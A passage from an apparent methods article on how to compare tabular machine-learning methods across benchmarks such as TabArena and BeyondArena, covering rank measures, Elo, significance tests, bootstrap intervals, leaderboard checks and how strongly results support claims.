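Here $\mu$ is the average true gap over all datasets of the kind the benchmark samples. The term $u_i$ is a real difference, which is large when dataset $i$ suits one of the methods unusually well. The term $e_i$ is the chance error from the rows in that dataset. If $u_i$ and $e_i$ have standard deviations $\omega$ and $s$, and the $N$ datasets are independent, the average gap has a standard error of

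$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + s^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose $\omega$ is 0.02 in ROC AUC and $s$ is 0.018, the standard error after 30 splits of the 600 patients. The standard error of the average is then 0.0063 with 18 datasets and 0.0023 with 142. Removing all chance error within the 18 datasets would lower the standard error from 0.0063 to 0.0047, and adding 15 datasets would lower it by about as much. More datasets reduce both parts of the error, which is why one split per dataset is usually enough for an overall ranking.

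This calculation requires all the gaps to be in the same unit. Benchmarks that mix metrics must first convert results to a common scale, and the choice of scale determines how much a tiny gap on a noisy dataset counts.

### Average rank, win rate and Elo

The simplest common scale is rank. A method's win rate follows directly from its average rank $\bar r$ among $M$ methods:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{M - \bar r}{M - 1}.$$

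In BeyondArena, the tuned and ensembled RealMLP has an average rank of 7.2 among 27 entries, so it wins 76% of its comparisons. Elo adds nothing to average rank as a way of ordering the methods, because when every method is compared with every other equally often, the best-fitting ratings rank the methods by total wins. On the launch leaderboards of both TabArena and BeyondArena, Elo and average rank give the same order.

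Average rank, win rate and Elo all ignore the size of a gap. Suppose method A scores 0.851 on the 600 patients and method B 0.850. With a standard error of 0.018, which method wins is close to chance. On a second dataset, with 100,000 test rows, B leads by 0.03. The two methods then tie with one win each, although B's win is much stronger evidence than A's.

Near-ties between many methods make this worse. If ten methods are equally good on a small dataset, each one's rank is a random number from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The dataset adds only noise to the average rank but has the same weight as any other. The advantage of ranks is that no single dataset can dominate the average, since with $M$ methods even a complete failure lowers a method by at most $M-1$ places.

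### Measures that use the size of the gap

Normalised error rescales the results on each dataset so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The rescaled gap between two methods therefore depends on which other methods are included. If ten methods span 0.01 in AUC, a gap of 0.001 between two of them becomes 0.1. Adding a linear model that scores 0.15 below the rest shrinks the same gap to less than 0.01. Normalised error therefore exaggerates chance differences most on datasets where all the methods are about equally good.

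TabArena's normalised score gives the best method 1 and the median method 0, and raises any negative score to 0. This prevents a very weak method from compressing the scale, but every method below the median scores 0, however badly it does.

Improvability is the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method, so it stays small when the gap is small. Going from an AUC of 0.850 to 0.851 lowers the error by 0.7%. But the best result on a noisy dataset is partly luck, which inflates improvability. If ten equally good methods with an AUC of 0.85 were tested on one fold of the running example, and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the luckiest would score about 0.038 above the average. A typical method would then have an improvability of 25%, even though none of the ten is better than the others. Averaging each method's errors over 30 splits before finding the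 best method, as Erickson and colleagues do, would lower this to about 15%. BeyondArena instead compares the methods with the best one on each split separately.

Other measures give extra weight to first places. The harmonic mean rank is the inverse of the average of $1/\text{rank}$. A method that ranks 1st on one dataset and 19th on another scores 1.9, which is better than the 5 scored by a method that ranks 5th on both. The ordinary average would favour the second method, since its average rank is 5 and the first method's is 10. Counting wins ignores every rank below first. Both the harmonic mean rank and win counts favour methods whose results vary a lot, whether the variation comes from real strengths or from chance.

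The choice of measure changes which method leads BeyondArena:

| Entry | Elo | Improvability (lower is better) | Harmonic mean rank | Wins on 142 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | **1283** | 10.3% | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | **9.6%** | 3.0 | 24.5 |
| TabICLv2 | 1205 | 9.8% | **2.7** | **33.3** |

RealMLP is seldom first but usually close to the top, while TabICLv2 is often first but sometimes far behind. TabPFN-2.6 did not run on the 22 largest datasets, so the benchmark uses the results of a default random forest for it there. *Beyond IID* allows authors to report whichever measure fits their question and recommends Elo if they have no preference. Each of these three models can come first under some measure, so this freedom is safe only if authors choose a measure before they see the results.

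### Friedman, Nemenyi and Wilcoxon tests

In 2006, Janez Demšar set out the standard procedure for testing differences between methods across datasets. It uses one result per method and dataset, usually the average over the outer splits. Overlap between splits invalidates the ordinary t-test on one dataset, but not this procedure, because it never uses the spread between splits. The procedure does assume that the datasets are independent.

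The procedure starts with the Friedman test, which checks whether the methods could all be equivalent. If they are, each of the $k$ methods should have an average rank near $(k+1)/2$. The test adds up the squared departures from that value:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar r_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

With ten methods, a test statistic above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level, which means only that at least one method differs from the others. A benchmark that includes weak baselines will almost always give a significant result, so the test provides little evidence about how the best methods rank.

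To find out which methods differ, the experimenter can use the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$\text{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

For ten methods at the 5% level, $q$ is 3.16, which already corrects for testing all 45 pairs. The critical difference is 3.2 ranks with 18 datasets, 1.9 with 51 and 1.1 with 142. A difference of 3.2 ranks corresponds to a 35-percentage-point gap in win rate.

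In the Nemenyi test, whether methods A and B differ significantly can depend on the other methods in the comparison, because each method that scores between A and B on a dataset widens the gap between their ranks on that dataset. Adding several variants of one model can therefore change whether two other models differ significantly.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test avoids this by using only the two methods being compared, A and B. The experimenter calculates the gap between them on each dataset, ranks the gaps by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for the datasets A won and those B won. The difference is significant if the two totals are very unequal. When many pairs are compared, Holm's correction adjusts the p-values. The test improves on counting wins because a tiny gap gets a low rank and has little effect, but a large chance gap on a noisy dataset still gets a high rank. The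 gaps also have to be on a comparable scale, so Purucker and colleagues apply the test to normalised errors.

The sign test compares two methods by counting the datasets on which each wins. If a new method beats its rival on 30 of TabArena's 51 datasets, the p-value is 0.26, because 51 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The method would need 33 wins for significance at the 5% level. If it won on 84 of 142 datasets, the same 59% win rate, the p-value would be about 0.04.

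These tests become unreliable when someone runs them on splits instead of datasets. BeyondArena reports that foundation models are significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets. It bases this on Wilcoxon tests over each dataset's outer splits, for datasets with more than three. The splits share rows, so the tests treat up to 60 dependent results as independent. The true number of clear wins is probably lower, especially among the small datasets, which have the most splits.

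### What the interval around an Elo rating covers

TabArena and BeyondArena use a bootstrap to give each Elo rating a 95% interval. They resample the results and refit all the ratings 100 times. Erickson and colleagues took the method from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer.

The interval's width depends on the unit the bootstrap draws. In TabArena, each entry plays about 35,000 matches, but matches on one dataset share the same rows and models, so they are far from independent. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole datasets, each with all its splits and matches. TabArena's published intervals extend about 25 points on either side of the estimate. Drawing single matches would give only about 5 points, so TabArena probably draws larger units.

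Resampling whole datasets accounts for both $u_i$ and $e_i$, since each dataset's result already contains its own chance error. The interval leaves out the effect of anything that stays the same in every round, such as the set of competing methods, the tuning budget, the metric and any bias from unsuitable splits. It also leaves out the effect of how the benchmark fills in missing results. TabArena's combined leaderboard gives the tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 a rating of 1414, with the usual narrow interval, but that rating uses random forest results on every dataset too large for TabPFNv2. The interval also doesn't account for kinds of datasets that the benchmark lacks, since no resample can contain them.

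TabArena fixes the default random forest at 1000 in every round, so each interval describes a method's lead over that forest and doesn't directly compare neighbouring methods. On the same leaderboard, RealMLP has 1569 points (1542 to 1595) and TabM has 1552 (1523 to 1573). This 17-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52% for RealMLP against TabM. A direct comparison would calculate the gap between their ratings in each round and take the interval of those gaps.

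### Few datasets or noisy datasets

Purucker and colleagues ran Friedman and Wilcoxon tests on BeyondArena's 27 entries, which are versions of 11 models and form 351 pairs. About 74% of the pairs differed significantly over all 142 datasets. They then repeated the tests on subsets of the data:

| Subset | Datasets | Pairs that differ significantly | Best average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i.i.d. | 103 | 75.5% | TabICLv2 |
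| Temporal | 21 | 43.9% | RealMLP |
| Grouped | 18 | 5.1% | RealMLP |
| With text columns | 16 | 24.2% | RealMLP |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | 46.4% | TabICLv2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | 61.0% | TabPFN-2.6 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | 55.8% | RealMLP |
| Over 100,000 | 22 | 55.8% | RealMLP |

The low figure for the grouped datasets is partly due to their small number. With 351 pairs, Holm's procedure requires the smallest p-values to be below about 0.00014. On 18 datasets, a Wilcoxon test gives such a p-value only if the worse method wins on at most three, all with gaps among the smallest.

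But the text subset has even fewer datasets and a stricter requirement, since the worse method can win on only one or two of the 16, and almost five times as many pairs still passed. Something about the grouped datasets must therefore make the methods harder to separate. One possible reason is chance error, because rows from the same group carry less information than independent rows. The methods may also perform more similarly on grouped data, or different grouped datasets may favour different methods. We can't tell from the percentages which of these explanations apply.

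The size classes give clearer evidence of noise within datasets. The smallest class has more than twice as many datasets as the largest, yet the tests separate fewer pairs of methods in it. Part of this contrast is artificial, because random forest results replace those of two foundation models on the largest datasets, which affects 51 of the 351 pairs. The class with 1,000 to 10,000 rows has no such substitutions, and the tests still separate more pairs there than in the smallest class, despite 14 fewer datasets. Repeating the tests on many random sets of 18 datasets drawn from the 103 i.i.d. ones would check directly whether the number of datasets matters. If about 5% of the pairs differed there too, the number of datasets would fully explain the result.

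Only 18 pairs of entries in the grouped subset differ significantly, so at least eight of the 26 other entries are not significantly worse than RealMLP, the top method. These results don't support Purucker and colleagues' view that RealMLP is a robust recommendation even though the rest of the order is uncertain.

### Oh's three checks on leaderboard claims

Oh examined what people usually take "state of the art" to mean beyond a better average score. For each pair among the 20 best entries on a leaderboard, Oh took the one with the better average and applied three checks:

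- **Effect size:** the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across datasets. A pair fails at 0.2 or less.
- **Win rate:** the share of datasets on which the leader is better. A pair fails at 60% or less.
- **Breakdown point:** the smallest share of datasets whose removal would erase the lead. A pair fails at 20% or less.

Oh applied them to TabArena's results from December 2025, separately for each type of task:

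| | Two classes | Three or more classes | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| Gap between first and second | 0.09% | 0.46% | 1.41% |
| Fail on effect size | 27.9% | 43.7% | 3.2% |
| Fail on win rate | 37.9% | 41.6% | 46.8% |
| Fail on breakdown point | 58.9% | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| Fail at least one | 61.1% | 58.9% | 58.4% |

Most of the failures come from the breakdown point because it is the strictest check. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 60% corresponds to an effect size of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% corresponds to one of 0.35.

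One objection is that these checks detect real differences between datasets rather than noise, and the equation $d_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$ shows that this is at least partly right. Suppose A is truly better by 0.005 on average, with $\omega = 0.02$ and no chance error. The effect size is 0.25, so A fails on both win rate and breakdown point, even though the measured gap on every dataset is exact. With a chance error of $s = 0.018$, the effect size falls to 0.19 and A fails the remaining check too. Either source of variation can cause a failure, and Oh does not establish which one matters more.

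Oh tested whether more tasks would help, using a language-model exam with 57 subjects. The failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, and Oh concluded that the cause was differences between subjects rather than too few subjects. But the effect size is a ratio that stays about the same regardless of the number of tasks, while the standard error of the average shrinks as tasks are added. Chance error within each subject would also keep the failure rate steady, so this result can't show which is the cause. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the datasets fixed and vary the number of test rows in each.

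Noise alone can't explain the results for two-class tasks. If the methods were all equally good, more than 90% of pairs would fail with 30 datasets, but only 61% did.

The regression column seems to reflect a problem with units. Oh compares average scores, and the gap between first and second place is 91 RMSE units, which suggests that the averages mix errors in dollars with errors in much smaller units. When one dataset's errors are far larger than those of the other 12, the effect size is about $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.28, for any pair of methods. Oh reports an average effect size of 0.28 over the 190 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The failures in this column therefore probably reflect which dataset has the largest numbers. TabArena's own ranking avoids the problem by using Elo.

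The checks are still useful for judging claims. A method that leads on average but loses on 45% of the datasets is not broadly better, whatever the cause. But a failed check doesn't show that the order of two methods is due to luck. The interval for their average gap is the right way to test for that.

### When two benchmarks would agree

A ranking is more convincing if a second benchmark with different datasets would reproduce it. *STRABLE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 108 tables with text columns, includes a mathematical model of how often that happens. It assumes that each benchmark draws its datasets independently from one population, and that the gaps between two methods vary normally around their true average. In the notation used above, a benchmark with $N$ datasets then puts the two methods in the right order with probability

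$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,|\mu|}{\nu}\right), \qquad \nu^2 = \omega^2 + s^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two independent benchmarks agree on the pair if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The expected Kendall's tau between them is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all pairs of methods. Between one benchmark and the true ranking, it is the average of $2p-1$, which is higher because only one side contains errors.

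With the earlier values of 0.02 and 0.018, $\nu$ is 0.027, and the model gives these probabilities:

| Datasets | Right order, true gap 0.005 | Two benchmarks agree | Right order, true gap 0.002 | Two benchmarks agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 78% | 66% | 62% | 53% |
| 51 | 91% | 83% | 70% | 58% |
| 142 | 99% | 97% | 81% | 69% |

The simplest version of the model gives every pair of methods the same $\nu$. A more realistic version lets $\nu$ differ between pairs, because two boosted-tree programs tend to do well on the same datasets, while a tree and a network may not. In that version, a method weaker than the second best can be the most likely to outrank the best one if its results vary more from dataset to dataset.

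The model also limits how often two benchmarks name different winners. With $k$ methods and a true lead of $\mu_1$ for the best one, the probability is at most

$$2(k-1)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu_1}{\nu}\right).$$

For ten methods, a lead of 0.005 and 142 datasets, the bound is 25%. With 51 datasets it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. The bound is loose because it is calculated as if every other method were as close to the best method as the second-best is.

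To estimate real agreement, *STRABLE* repeatedly split its tables into two separate sets and compared the resulting rankings. With 54 tables in each set, tau was 0.86, so about 7% of the pairs changed order. Extrapolating to 108 tables gave a tau of 0.90 between the rankings from two benchmarks and 0.93 between one benchmark's ranking and the true ranking.

Two halves of one collection are more alike than two benchmarks from different teams, because they share the same curators, sources and selection rules. The average also includes many pairs of a strong and a weak method, which are easy to rank. The true ranking also depends on which population the tables come from. Tau fell to 0.09 between the ranking on the third of the tables with the shortest text entries and the ranking on the third with the longest. A benchmark can thus be large enough to rank methods reliably for its own mix of tables,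 while the ranking changes almost completely for another mix.

In a more realistic test, *Beyond IID* compares 49 of TabArena's datasets with 20 others that meet TabArena's rules on size and i.i.d. data. Foundation models dominated the first set, but RealMLP outperformed them on the second. Several of the 20 are near TabArena's upper size limit, and many have a large number of columns or categories. Although both sets meet the same written rules, they are not the random draws from one population that the model assumes.

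### Which datasets can stand for small data

To compare methods on small data, researchers can collect datasets that are small to begin with or take small samples from large ones. With sampling, the leftover rows make a large test set, so the scores are precise, and researchers can draw as many training sets as they need. But 200 rows from a national survey may differ from a clinical study of 200 patients in their columns, measurements and missing values.

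In 2024, Ricardo Knauer, Marvin Grimm and Erik Rodner introduced PMLBmini, a benchmark of 44 two-class datasets with at most 500 rows each. They found that deep networks and automated machine learning systems often did not do appreciably better than logistic regression. The methods may be equally good, or the test sets may be too small to reveal a difference. The datasets also come from a collection that replaces text categories with integer codes, as *STRABLE* points out, so the comparison can't show how well a method handles the original categories.

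Shivam Shrivastava compared the two routes in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, whose prediction of unstable rankings at small sizes proved wrong. The study ranked seven synthetic-data generators by how well classifiers trained on their synthetic rows predicted real ones, using four clinical datasets with 179 to 460 training rows and samples from eight large datasets. Shrivastava compared each clinical dataset's ranking with those on the eight samples of the closest size. The average tau was between 0.57 and 0.64, and single comparisons ranged from 0.24 to 0.90. Shrivastava concluded that sampled datasets are a doubtful substitute for small ones.

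However, tau calculated from the published scores averages about 0.62 between pairs of sampled datasets with 200 training rows and 0.63 between pairs with 500. The clinical datasets therefore agree with the sampled ones about as well as the sampled ones agree with each other. A deep generator came first or tied for first on three of the four clinical datasets, but one also came first on three of the eight samples with 200 rows. The moderate agreement shows that rankings differ from one dataset to the next, and sampling may have little to do with those differences.

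However, chance error could hide a real effect of sampling. Each clinical dataset had one split, with a fifth of the rows used for testing, so two of them had about 60 test rows. Four datasets are also too few to detect anything but a large effect. The study ranked generators, so it is only indirect evidence about prediction methods.

BeyondArena's 52 datasets with 100 to 1,000 training rows are better evidence about prediction on small i.i.d. data than datasets sampled from larger ones, because they are small from the start and the benchmark repeats their splits many times. Claims about small clinical studies require evidence from small clinical datasets. Sampled datasets are useful for studying how a ranking changes with the number of training rows, since everything else stays the same.

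### What the evidence allows authors to claim

Oh counted how often accepted papers at six large AI conferences mention the state of the art in their abstracts. In 2025 the share ranged from 20% to 41%. Oh recommends more exact phrases, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", together with win rates and effect sizes. That is good advice, and it costs nothing, because the authors already have the numbers. The tests and intervals allow a more detailed scale:

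| Evidence | Wording it supports |
| --- | --- |
| A has the best average, with no interval or test | "A had the best average rank on these 51 datasets." |
| The interval for the gap between A and B includes zero | "The results do not show which of A and B is better." |
| That interval lies inside a margin chosen in advance | "A and B are practically equivalent on average on datasets like these." |
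| A significant gap on one dataset, after correction | "A is better than B on this task at this training size." |
| A significant gap across datasets, after correction | "A is better than B on average on datasets like these." |
| The same, and A wins on most datasets | "A is usually better than B", with the win rate |
| The same result on a separately collected set of datasets | "A is usually better than B on this kind of data." |

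A claim that a method ranks best on "datasets like these" should state the size range, the type of split and the tuning budget. For BeyondArena's grouped data, the claim should be that RealMLP had the best average rank on 18 datasets, but that its differences from at least eight other entries were not statistically significant.
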